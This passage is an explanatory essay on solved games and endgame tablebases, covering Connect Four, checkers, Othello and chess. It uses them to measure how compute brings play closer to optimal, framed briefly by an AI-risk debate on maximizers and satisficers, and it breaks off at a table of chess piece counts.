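# Solved games and endgame tablebases as evidence on how compute closes the gap to optimal play

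## What it means to solve a game, and how distance from optimal play is measured

Computing power gets cheaper every year, and AI systems built with more of it usually make better choices. In most fields, nobody can tell whether these systems approach perfect choices as compute grows or level off well short of them, because nobody knows what the perfect choices are. People can see whether a medical diagnosis or an investment turned out well, but not whether it was the best one available. For some board games, researchers can calculate the right moves, because the rules are complete, both players see the whole position and the winner is never in dispute. They have solved Connect Four, checkers and all chess endings with few pieces. Nobody has solved chess as a whole, or Go, although programs play both far above human level. Where a solution exists, anyone can compare a strong player's moves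 with it and count the mistakes.

The count is relevant to a dispute about AI risk. A maximizer always seeks the highest attainable value, while a satisficer is an agent that stops at an option that is good enough. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), trained models never satisfy their objective perfectly. The paper treats this discrepancy as containable while optimization stays limited, but as a source of serious failure once optimization becomes strong. If that is right, it matters a good deal how much optimization a given amount of compute produces. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers abandon optimizing altogether and adopt satisficing instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the policy a system learns may differ substantially from the idealized optimal policy, which maximizes expected return.

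Solved games let us measure how far a program's play falls short of optimal. That measurement alone doesn't show whether a program that misses the best move was searching for it or only for a move that was good enough.

### The value of a position

The theory covers games in which two players move in turn, with no dice and no hidden cards, one side's gain is the other's loss, and every game comes to an end. Write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the viewpoint of the player about to move. When the game is over, the rules supply the value. For every other position p, Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives the standard recursion:

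V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p·m)

Here p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and a good result for the opponent is a bad one for the player who just moved. V(p) is the game-theoretic value, the result that follows from p when neither side makes a mistake. Perfect play means choosing, in every position the player meets, a move that preserves the position's value.

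A small game illustrates the recursion. Ten counters lie on a table, each player in turn takes one, two or three, and whoever takes the last one wins. The recursion starts from the end of the game. With no counters left, the player to move has already lost, so the value is −1. With one, two or three left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves three, two or one, each of which is a win for the opponent, so four is lost. With five, six or seven left, the player to move wins by leaving four. With eight left, every move leaves seven, six or five, so eight is also lost. Nine and ten are wins because the player to move can leave eight.

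| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the player to move | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Take this many to win | over | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 1 | 2 |

A player who must move when the number of counters is a multiple of four loses against optimal play, because the opponent can answer any move of k counters by taking 4 − k. The first player can therefore win from ten, but only by taking two to leave eight.

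Working backward from finished games in this way is called retrograde analysis. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes it as the standard method for finding the value of every position in a game. The table above is a small tablebase. A chess tablebase records the same kind of information for every position with up to a certain number of pieces.

### How much of the game a solution covers

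"Solved" can mean several things, and the differences matter once opponents start making mistakes.

An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. The usual example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never does harm in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Hex has no draws, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't show what it is.

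A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value against any replies. In the counter game, a short strategy is to take two from ten and then always leave a multiple of four. Play can then reach every heap size except nine. If the first player blunders by taking one, the second player could win by taking one of the remaining nine, but the weak solution has no entry for nine. It doesn't need one, because the second player's starting value was a loss, which any move secures. Takizawa likewise notes that in a drawn game, a strategy that guarantees a draw remains a valid weak solution even if it passes up a win after an opponent's error.

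A semi-strong solution, which Takizawa proposed, fills that gap. It must give the exact value of every position that can arise when one player follows the solution's moves throughout and the other makes any legal moves, whichever of the two moves first. This includes the position with nine counters. A strong solution covers every position that legal play can reach, including those that arise only after both sides have erred.

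Semi-strong and strong solutions are the same in the counter game but differ in larger games. Takizawa compares weak, semi-strong and strong solutions on an idealized tree with b moves in each position and a length of d plies, where a ply is one move by one player. With the best possible ordering of moves, a weak solution takes about b^(d/2) positions and a semi-strong one takes at most on the order of d times as many. A strong solution that lists the full tree takes b^d. With ten moves and twenty plies, the weak solution takes about ten billion positions, the semi-strong one at most on the order of twenty times as many, and the strong one a hundred billion billion.

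Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, grade programs along similar lines. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, and an expert finds a best move in any legal position. Their example is a game of Nim that starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning first move is to take the whole heap of two. After that, each move must remove one counter, so a program can become a champion by memorizing one move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where the heap of two remains but some of the singles are gone, which requires telling whether the number of singles is odd or even. Zhou and Riis expect a neural network trained by self-play to fail at this.

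### Measuring the gap

The most direct measure is the rate of outcome-changing errors: moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used this definition on millions of human chess moves in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They considered judging the moves with a strong chess program but decided against it, because such a program may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result, and it is hard to call the other move a mistake. An exact solver, meaning a program or table that always returns the true value of a position, avoids this problem.

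An error rate can depend heavily on which positions are counted. Anderson and colleagues leave out lost positions, where no move can make things worse, and positions where every legal move keeps the value. In the counter game, a player who moves at random errs 45% of the time, averaged over heaps of one to ten. No error is possible with heaps of one, four or eight, and excluding those heaps raises the same player's error rate to 64%.

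Error rates per move also understate the effect of errors on results, because one error against a perfect opponent is enough to lose the right result. A player who errs in 1% of decisions, independently each time, keeps the right result through forty decisions in only about two-thirds of games.

A player can avoid every error that would change the outcome and still take longer than necessary to win. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, count any move that preserves the result as correct, so a program need not take the quickest win. Chess tablebases often also store the depth to mate, which is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner plays the fastest win and the loser holds out as long as possible. This makes it possible to count the extra moves. Extra moves can turn a win into a draw, because chess's fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty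 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues leave open how often this would happen to a program that keeps delaying mate. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, announced a new network output that predicts how much of the game remains, partly so that the search would take the shorter route to a win and shuffle its pieces less (Lc0, 2020).

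Shuffling also shows how much the word "maximizer" depends on how play is scored. A program that makes aimless moves in a won position but eventually wins has maximized perfectly if only the result counts, but it looks like a satisficer if the number of moves counts too.

Ratings measure the gap through results. On the Elo scale, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

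E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with 1 for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 120 gives about two thirds. Only differences mean anything, so the zero can go anywhere. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, put it at perfect play, which was possible because a program exists that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. A rating of −400 then means an expected score of 0.09 against a perfect player. (Jones had each pair of players swap sides, since the first player in Hex has a forced win.)

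Elo assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is a weakness, and Jones points out that in rock-paper-scissors the ratings carry no information. Another weakness is that the many draws in high-level chess compress the scale, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues remark in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Two players of quite different quality may have similar ratings because most of their games are drawn.

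Raw match results need no model of this kind, but they depend even more on the opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a neural-network player for the chess ending of king and rook against king. It forces mate from 61.79% of positions against one optimal defender, but from 8.66% against every possible defense. A single defender, even an optimal one, tests only the positions its own moves lead to, and other moves, including objectively worse ones, can lead to positions where the player errs.

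Two reasonable measures can rank the same players in opposite order. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained programs to play Chomp, in which each move removes a square of a rectangular grid together with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. One version received hints from an exact solver during training. On the 10×11 board it made no mistakes in 60 games against itself, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. On the 9×10 board it played only 34 of 60 games without a mistake, but it found a best move in all 34 test positions. The program is therefore better on the larger board when measured by whole games, but better on the smaller one when measured by test positions. The samples are small, but Kong and colleagues plausibly suggest that the program lapsed on 10×11 because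 flawless games may leave it brittle in positions that flawless play never reaches.

### What the compute pays for

Training compute is the calculation done once, before match play, to adjust a program's network. Search compute is the calculation done on every move during play. To train AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate practice games and 64 later-generation TPUs to train the network. In match play, the finished program ran on a single machine with four TPUs and took one minute a move. Jones explains that training takes more compute because it has to improve the network across all the positions that may arise, while search has to find a good move in only one.

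Storage is a separate resource, and it can save computation. The ten-counter game can be played out in 274 ways. A program can skip many of them, because it can stop searching a position once it finds a winning move there. Without memory, however, it repeats work. To show that eight counters lose, it must evaluate seven, six and five, and for each of those it must evaluate four again. The table above replaces that search with eleven entries. The rule about multiples of four replaces the table with one line, but someone has to discover such a rule, and for most games nobody has found one.

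Much of the later evidence concerns AlphaZero-style programs, which learn by playing themselves. Older chess programs, as Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recounts, combined a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. In AlphaZero a neural network takes over the scoring. Given a position, it returns a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result. The search then runs many simulated lines of play. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

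Q + C × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

where Q is the average result found behind that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, and C is a constant that sets how much exploring to do. A move with few visits gets a bonus, which shrinks as the visits accumulate. The program chooses its move by the visit counts and plays the game out to a final result z. Training then adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z and its move probabilities come closer to the visit counts. Search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so the network keeps learning from a player somewhat stronger than itself, and the next round of games starts from a higher level.

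The network learns to predict the results of games between fallible copies of the program. Those results can differ from the game-theoretic value V(p), which nothing in this loop computes. When Kong and colleagues checked an AlphaZero-style Connect Four program against an exact solver, they found 814 positions in its self-play games that were lost for the player to move. In 117 of them, that player went on to win because the opponent missed a forced win, so training on these games would label those lost positions as wins.

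## How Connect Four, checkers and Othello were solved, and what it cost

The recursion for V(p) can in principle solve a game, but applied directly it visits every reachable position. The researchers who solved Connect Four, checkers and Othello made the computation manageable by storing values compactly and proving that most positions don't affect the answer.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows, and each disc falls to the lowest free square of its column. Whoever first lines up four of their own discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. If the board fills up without such a line, the game is a draw. James Allen announced on 1 October 1988 that the player who moves first can force a win. Victor Allis, a student in Amsterdam, independently found the same result and announced it 15 days later,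 according to Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground*.

In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) first calculated how much storage retrograde analysis would need. A short program gave an upper bound of 7.1 × 10^13 positions. Retrograde analysis only has to store two neighbouring levels of the game at a time, such as all positions with 36 discs and all positions with 37. At two bits per position, that still required at least four terabytes, which Allis thought unrealistic.

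Allis therefore replaced much of the calculation with rules. If the board has an even number of rows and the second player always answers in the column the first player just used, the second player gets every square in the even rows. Every vertical or diagonal line of four passes through an even row, so the first player can only win with a horizontal line in an odd row.

On a board with six columns, the second player can also prevent a horizontal line of four in an odd row. When the first player first plays in one of the two middle columns, the second player plays in the other, and afterwards replies on top of the first player's disc wherever there is room. This gives the second player at least one of the two middle squares in every odd row, and every horizontal line of four needs both. The second player therefore never loses with this strategy, which can be proved without searching any positions.

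Allis's program, VICTOR, used nine rules, each proven correct. On the standard board, rules of this kind guarantee the second player at least a draw unless the first player starts in the middle column. The rules could not settle the middle opening, so Allis combined them with several kinds of search, run on two Sun-4 workstations, and found a win for the first player. With a database of about half a million positions, VICTOR could then win every game as first player in real time.

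This was a weak solution. Tromp aimed for a strong one and calculated the value of every position that can arise after eight plies, which took about 40,000 hours on workstations at the Dutch research institute CWI. The table compresses to 12 kilobytes, and a search that uses it can evaluate any position within seconds. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connect-4* (1995) offers 67,557 of these positions as training data.

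Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, finally produced a table of the whole game. It covers exactly 4,531,985,219,092 positions, about a sixteenth of Allis's upper bound. (A figure of 10^14 also circulates. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Solving Checkers*, used it to compare the sizes of solved games, but it is older and about 22 times too large.)

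The table consists of binary decision diagrams, which store sets of positions without listing them. The program writes each position as a string of bits. To check whether a position belongs to a set, it starts at the top node of the diagram, reads the bit named there, and follows one of two arrows depending on whether that bit is 0 or 1. It repeats this at each node until it reaches an end point marked "true" or "false". To keep the diagram small, the program removes nodes whose two arrows lead to the same place and merges nodes with identical continuations.

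The set of all 50-bit strings with an even number of ones has 2^49 members, about 560 trillion. The diagram only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so it has one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, 99 in total. Sets with less regular structure don't compress as well.

The diagrams also let a program process whole sets of positions at once. Böck's program started from the empty board and computed the set of all positions after each ply, up to ply 42. Then it worked backward, using the recursion for V(p) to sort each set into wins, draws and losses, as many as 497 billion positions at a time.

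The size of the diagrams depends on how the bits describe the board. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann, who pioneered the method, used 85 bits, two for each square and one for the player to move. They proved that with this encoding the number of nodes grows exponentially with board size. Böck used only 50 bits. In each column, a 1 marks the lowest free square, and the bits below it show who owns each disc. Böck's calculation took 47 hours on one core of a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, and the finished table takes up 89.6 GB, storing roughly fifty positions per byte. Edelkamp and colleagues had estimated 93 days on a machine with 192 GB for an earlier method that combined diagrams with ordinary search.

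### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, a hundred million times as many as Connect Four, although some can't arise in a game. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started the Chinook project in 1989 to build a program that could challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their title match in 1992, withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. The team was also trying to solve the game, and in 2007 it announced a weak solution, which showed that checkers is a draw with perfect play.

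The proof works from both ends of the game. Working backward from the end, retrograde analysis gave the value of every position with one piece, then two, and eventually up to ten. These databases hold 39 trillion positions in 237 GB, less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions. But captures are compulsory, so games soon come down to ten pieces, and a single lookup then gives the result. In one ten-piece ending, that lookup replaces the 279 plies it takes to win. The databases also helped Chinook in ordinary play, and in the University of Alberta's *Endgame Databases* its team called them pivotal to the program's success.

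The program had to search forward from the start of the game, and the standard method for this is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found a move that draws, then finds that the opponent can answer another move with a win. The second move is worse than the draw whatever the opponent's other replies lead to, so the program skips those replies. In general, it keeps track of two bounds. Alpha is the result that the player to move can already guarantee, and beta is the best result that the opponent's known options still allow that player. A result outside these bounds can't change the answer.

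The savings depend on the order in which the program tries moves. To prove that one side can draw, it needs one good move in each position where that side is to move, but it must answer every reply by the opponent. If it always tries the good move first, the tree branches only at every other ply, so a weak solution can require only about b^(d/2) positions. If it tries the good move last, it saves little or nothing. A program that plays well is therefore also much better at proving results.

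Alpha-beta follows each line to the end before it turns to the next. Proof-number search, which Allis described in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, continues from the position where a proof seems to need the least work. To prove that White can win, the program gives each unresolved position a proof number, a lower bound on how many further positions it must settle. An unexamined position counts as 1. When White is to move, one winning move is enough, so the position's proof number is the smallest among the positions that follow. When the opponent is to move, White must have an answer to every reply, so the proof number is the sum. If one White move leaves the opponent two unexamined replies and another leaves twelve, their proof numbers are 2 and 12, and the search continues with the first. A second number measures the work needed to show that White can't win.

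Schaeffer and colleagues found that neither method by itself was effective for checkers, so they combined the two. A program called the proof-tree manager stored the growing proof and used proof-number search to pick several hundred positions at a time to examine. Other computers, about fifty on average in the final year, ran solvers on these positions. A solver first ran Chinook's alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds, looking 17 to 23 plies ahead, to get a score. If the result was inconclusive, the solver spent up to 100 seconds looking for a proof with a version of proof-number search that needs less memory.

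The manager used Chinook's scores, in which a checker is worth 100 points, to postpone work. For the first opening they solved, Schaeffer and colleagues had the manager treat any position with a score beyond 125 points as a proven win or loss. Once the proof was complete under that assumption, the manager raised the threshold by five points and repaired the parts of the proof that no longer held, repeating this until no assumptions remained. The team also gave the manager a line of play that human experts considered best for both sides. Without one, the program spent considerable effort "flailing about" in search of the important lines.

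Most of the search effort went into proving likely wins and losses, including in positions that checkers experts would consider decided. The losing side can always give away another piece to delay reaching the databases, and the proof must include a reply to every such move.

The first opening solved, the White Doctor, is a draw, although Black starts it with a very large positional disadvantage. It was also the opening of the decisive game in the 1992 match. Solving checkers required analyzing only 19 of the roughly 300 three-ply openings, because more than 100 duplicate others and alpha-beta pruning made the other openings irrelevant to the result.

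The stored proof tree contains about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more. The search therefore covered about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions, or one in five million. Including the 39 trillion database positions raises this to about one in 3.6 million. The team also estimated what databases or search alone would have required. Databases for the whole game would have had 5 × 10^20 entries. The estimate for alpha-beta search without databases was deliberately optimistic. It assumed perfect move ordering and games of 70 plies, with 23 captures and eight moves to consider at each of the other 47 plies. The search would still have covered 8^(47/2), or about 10^21 positions.

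### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any opposing discs they enclose in a straight line. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that Othello too is a draw with perfect play.

The proof relied on Edax, an existing Othello program that can calculate the exact result of a position with 36 or fewer empty squares, though this may take a while. Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten discs have been placed, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position. Edax then spent ten seconds on one core estimating the result of each, or longer if the estimate was close to a draw. From these, Takizawa selected 2,587 positions with a predicted result for each, chosen so that the starting position must be a draw if all the predictions are right.

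To check each prediction, an algorithm similar to alpha-beta searched another 14 discs deeper, to positions with 36 empty squares. It used rough estimates to choose which of these positions would be enough for a proof, and Edax solved them exactly. When an exact result contradicted an estimate, the algorithm corrected the estimate and chose again, until no positions were left to check. All 2,587 predictions were right, and confirming them required Edax to solve about 1.5 billion of these positions by searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions, about 15,000 times as many as in the forward search for checkers.

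Takizawa ran this on a supercomputer at the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. The paper reports a search speed of about 12 million positions per second per gigahertz on each core, which implies around 1,300 years of work for a single 3 GHz core. The ten-second estimates would have taken that core less than a year. Edax's evaluations of the selected early positions were correct, and even counting the longer searches, they took a very small fraction of the computing needed to prove them. Its quick estimates deeper in the game were less reliable. As in checkers, much of the computing went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, and Takizawa concludes that no lead is large enough to make the proof unnecessary.

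Nobody had independently verified the result when Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported it that November. The main check since then came from Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a thread that the user ernest started on a computer-chess forum, another participant worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might make it miss moves. Delorme read the modified code and approved it, explaining that Edax already turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position to the end. His review supports the method, but nobody appears to have repeated the calculation. Takizawa used error-correcting memory for the vast majority of the work and published the programs and results. An undetected fault is possible, but it would have to pass through many layers of alternatives to change the final draw, so the result is probably safe.

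### What it costs to punish mistakes

Checkers and Othello have been weakly solved, so their solutions may not show how to exploit a blunder. Takizawa has since measured how much larger a semi-strong solution is than a weak one, using Connect Four and a smaller, 6×6 version of Othello.

| Positions covered | Weak | Semi-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, 6×6 | 1.3 billion | 43 billion | more than 4.5 trillion |
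| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 4.5 trillion |

In Connect Four, the strong solution covers 9,074 times as many positions as the semi-strong one, which covers about five times as many as the weak one. The 9,074-fold reduction is in the size of the proof, not in computing time, because Takizawa relied on an existing strong solution, Böck's complete table, to put the best move first in every position. The Othello calculation had no such table, and its semi-strong proof was 32 times larger than the weak one. The attempt to list all Othello positions ran out of storage with only 25 of the 36 squares filled.

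A player needs far less than the whole proof. Takizawa kept 97 million of the 43 billion positions in the 6×6 Othello calculation, about 0.2%, and these are enough to respond perfectly to anything an opponent does. The rest are needed only to show that the stored values are right. In Connect Four, the stored part is a much larger share, about two thirds of the total.

### Faster machines and better methods

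The Alberta team finished its databases for up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years. When it restarted the project in 2001, the same databases took a month. Because the positions were the same, this speed-up of about 84 times is the best evidence here for what hardware contributed. However, it is based on elapsed time, and the team doesn't separate the effects of faster processors from those of more memory or better code. Going from eight pieces to ten multiplies the number of positions by 88, so a speed-up of this size is enough to add about two pieces.

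Böck provides the cleanest comparisons of the effect of better methods, because the different methods ran on the same hardware. 128 GB of memory was enough to solve the standard Connect Four board with the 50-bit encoding, but not with the older 85-bit encoding. Böck also used alpha-beta search to find the fastest forced win, which comes with the 41st of the 42 discs. The search took 128 seconds by itself and 9.2 seconds with access to the finished table.

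In checkers, combining databases with forward search cut the work from about 10^21 positions to about 10^14. By these figures, the methods contributed far more than the hardware did. But the databases were practical only because disks and memory had become large enough to hold them, so part of that reduction was also due to better hardware.

Böck evaluated all 184,275 of Tromp's eight-ply positions in about five hours on 16 cores, after spending 47 hours computing the main table. That is about 130 core-hours, compared with Tromp's 40,000 workstation hours. The two calculations were done about thirty years apart with different methods, and the record doesn't show how much of the 300-fold difference came from newer hardware and how much from the change in method.

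Adding processors doesn't speed up the search proportionally either. Alpha-beta uses earlier results to skip positions, but processors working in parallel start before the others' results are available. Takizawa limited this inefficiency by splitting Othello into 1.5 billion separate problems and running most of the lopsided ones on a single core each.

The three games also allow a rough comparison of size with effort.

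| Game | Possible positions | Searched for a weak solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 9.6 × 10^7 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 10^14 | 1 in 5 million |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1 in 7 billion |

In each row, the number of positions searched is close to the two-thirds power of the number of possible positions. If that pattern held, a game with a thousand times more positions would need about a hundred times more work. I would not put much weight on it, because it rests on only three games, which researchers picked because they looked solvable. The Connect Four figure also assumes perfect move ordering, and the checkers and Othello figures may count some positions more than once.

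### What the proof added to Chinook

Chinook was already stronger than every human player when the team resumed work in 2001. But a winning record only compares a player with its opponents. If Chinook had made an outcome-changing error in every tenth game and nobody had been good enough to exploit it, its results would have looked the same. The results also didn't settle whether Chinook was better than Tinsley, because the two never finished their second match. A program that follows the proof can't lose to any opponent, so its gap to optimal play is zero when measured by match results from the starting position.

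The checkers proof confirmed what grandmasters had believed for decades, that the game is a draw. Othello experts expected the same of their game. When the Alberta team compared the main lines of the checkers proof with published human analysis, it found only unimportant errors, all in the human analysis. This makes expert opinion about unsolved games slightly more credible. But experts can correctly judge the starting position to be a draw and still make many mistakes in the sixty moves that follow.

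We can't infer from these results how close the best players of an unsolved game are to perfect play, or how much compute perfect play would take, except as an upper limit. In both checkers and Othello, much of the computing went into confirming what the program had already estimated. A program might therefore play perfectly long before anyone has enough compute to solve the game, but its developers would have no exact solver to check it against.

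## Chess endgame tablebases and the cost of each added piece

Nobody has solved chess from its starting position, but anyone with a web browser can look up the exact value of almost any position with seven or fewer pieces, including kings. Programmers have been building these tables since 1970, repeating much the same computation with one more piece each time. No other game has as long a record of how the computing resources needed for exact answers grow with the size of the problem.

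### Building a table

A tablebase consists of many separate tables, one for each combination of pieces, such as king and rook against king. The program that builds a table starts by listing the positions, leaving out symmetrical duplicates. Two kings can stand on an otherwise empty board in 3,612 ways without touching. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, so only 462 of these arrangements are needed. Pawns move in only one direction, so with pawns on the board only left-right reflection preserves the result, and 1,806 arrangements remain. Most tables ignore castling. Kryukov, in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* (2025), found that castling is still possible in fewer than 0.2% of eight-piece positions.

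The program then runs the retrograde analysis. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move and works backward. It marks a position as won as soon as it finds a move that leads to a lost position, but it marks a position as lost only after checking that every legal move gives the opponent a won position. It alternates between these two steps, finding longer and longer wins, until a round marks no new positions. The positions still unmarked are draws.

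In *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Ronald de Man, creator of the widely used Syzygy tablebases, posted the results for king and two knights against king under the forum name syzygy. Of the 1,573,368 positions, White wins 77 with White to move and 15 with Black to move. The longest win takes one move, so tablebase generation stops almost immediately, and the remaining positions are draws.

Captures and promotions lead to positions in other tables, which the programmer must build first. A capture leads to a table with one piece fewer. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but removes a pawn, so the programmer has to finish the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on. *Op1* (2026), an article by the free chess server Lichess about its newest tables, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, which depends on 175 other eight-piece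 endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to eight, but some values would be wrong, because occasionally only a promotion to a lesser piece works.

Finally, the program compresses the table. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (2018), revoof reports that the seven-piece Syzygy files take up about 0.35 bits per position. They are this small partly because long runs of positions have the same value. Also, a program using the table can check captures itself, so when an immediate capture secures a draw, the file may list the position as a loss if that compresses better. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), syzygy describes the ending of four knights against two rooks, where an immediate capture secures 97 billion of the 222 billion draws with White to move.

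### What counts as a win

Tables also store a distance, which keeps a program from shuffling its pieces in a won position. Depth to mate counts the moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion stops earlier if the winning side can make a capture or promotion that keeps the win, and depth to zeroing also stops at a pawn move that keeps the win. Suppose a player can either mate in two moves or capture a rook and mate two moves after that. Both choices win, but a program that minimizes depth to mate will choose the mate in two, while one that minimizes depth to conversion will take the rook, because the capture comes one move sooner.

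The fifty-move rule makes a position's value depend on the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, as well as on the board. If the winning side needs 30 moves to reach the next capture or pawn move, the position is a win when the count is zero but a draw when each player has already made 25 moves without one. As Haworth (2014) explains in *Chess Endgame News*, the Syzygy tables use five values instead of three, adding the "cursed win", a forced mate that the rule turns into a draw, and the "blessed loss", the same result from the losing side's perspective. For endings with up to five pieces, Huntington and Haworth (2015), in *Depth to Mate and the 50-Move Rule*, produced tables that also account for the current move count.

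Cursed wins can be very rare. With five knights against a queen, they make up about 15 million of nearly 100 billion wins with White to move. But they have led to rule changes. In 1988 the international chess federation, FIDE, allowed 75 moves in six endings because tablebases had found wins that took more than fifty. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992. In correspondence chess, players can claim a win from a tablebase regardless of the fifty-move rule, so a position that is drawn over the board can be won by correspondence.

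### From three pieces to seven

Richard Bellman proposed solving chess endings by retrograde analysis in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis covered six endings with three or four pieces. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson used a table for queen against rook in a match with the American grandmaster Walter Browne. Thompson and others later extended the tables to five pieces, and Lewis Stiller published results for some six-piece endings in 1991. Haworth (2005) reported that Eugene Nalimov had completed the six-piece set, which took up 1.2 TB.

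A team at Moscow State University finished the first seven-piece set in 2012 on the Lomonosov supercomputer, though it skipped the endings in which a lone king faces six pieces. The files took up about 140 TB, according to ChessBase (2022), a chess news site. In 2018, Bojun Guo and de Man released the first free and complete set. Guo ran de Man's program for five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

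The seven-piece Syzygy set takes up 18.4 TB. At both six and seven pieces, Syzygy is about seven and a half times smaller than the earlier sets because it stores a different distance and compresses better. Adding another piece increases the size by more than that factor.

### The missing eight-piece tables

No complete eight-piece set exists, but the physicist Marc Bourzutschky has computed a useful part of it, called op1. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and every capture leads to the existing seven-piece tables. Bourzutschky could therefore skip the endings in which these pawns promote. The restriction also saves a lot of space, since only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns form such a pair.

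Op1 contains about 5 × 10^14 positions, or 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people and programs reach in games. Lichess suggests that this is because a game starts with eight opposing pairs of pawns, and at least one pair often survives. The files take up 63 TiB, about 69 TB. Bourzutschky's internet connection in the United States was too slow to transfer them, so they were shipped across the Atlantic on three hard disks.

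Bourzutschky has also solved some nine-piece endings with two opposing pairs. *Tablebase suggestion* estimates that these need 1.2 GB of memory, compared with 82.5 GB for op1. The program can handle each placement of the paired pawns separately. That leaves five other pieces to place in the nine-piece endings but six in op1, so the nine-piece endings are easier to solve.

Memory used to look like the main obstacle to generating the full eight-piece set. In *What is the best way to obtain the 7-piece tablebases?*, Corbit (2020) estimated that 2,000 TB of disk space would cost $40,000 and memory $640,000, and expected memory to remain the larger expense. De Man has since written a generator that needs 128 GB of memory, about a five-hundredth of the amount Corbit budgeted for.

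The new program divides a table into slices, one for each arrangement of the two kings. A king moves at most one square at a time, so the program only needs the slices around the moving king, and 19 of them are always enough. For the largest endings, these take up 98 GB at one bit per position, and the rest can stay on disk. Urban Koistinen proposed the same scheme in 2010, about sixteen years before anyone used it for eight pieces.

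One of de Man's first tables, four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes to generate on a desktop computer. The largest endings without pawns have about 48 times as many positions, because no two of their pieces are identical, and might take 12 or 13 days each. The 792 endings with one pawn are harder, and at a month each they alone would keep one machine busy for 66 years. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that the whole set would take about three years using 150 large hard disks, but the estimate assumed five hours per calculation, which de Man considers far too optimistic.

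Many of the tables can be computed in parallel. Another participant in the discussion estimated that about a hundred machines could finish within a year at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. De Man still doubts that the set will be complete by the end of 2030, and asks who would want to host 2 PB of data. Plenty of companies could afford it, so if the tables are still missing in 2030, lack of interest will be a better explanation than lack of computing power.

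Even exact solvers can contain mistakes. For four knights against two rooks, de Man's statistics match Bourzutschky's. For five knights against a queen, Bourzutschky counted 459 more wins for White than de Man with White to move, out of about 100 billion, and 2,279 more with Black to move, out of 65 billion. De Man had not found the cause when he reported the discrepancy in June 2026. The larger difference is less than one position in 25 million, far too few to matter when grading a player against a table.

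### What one more piece costs

Kryukov's exact counts and the sizes of the Syzygy files show how the cost has grown.

| Pieces | Positions | Growth | Storage | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
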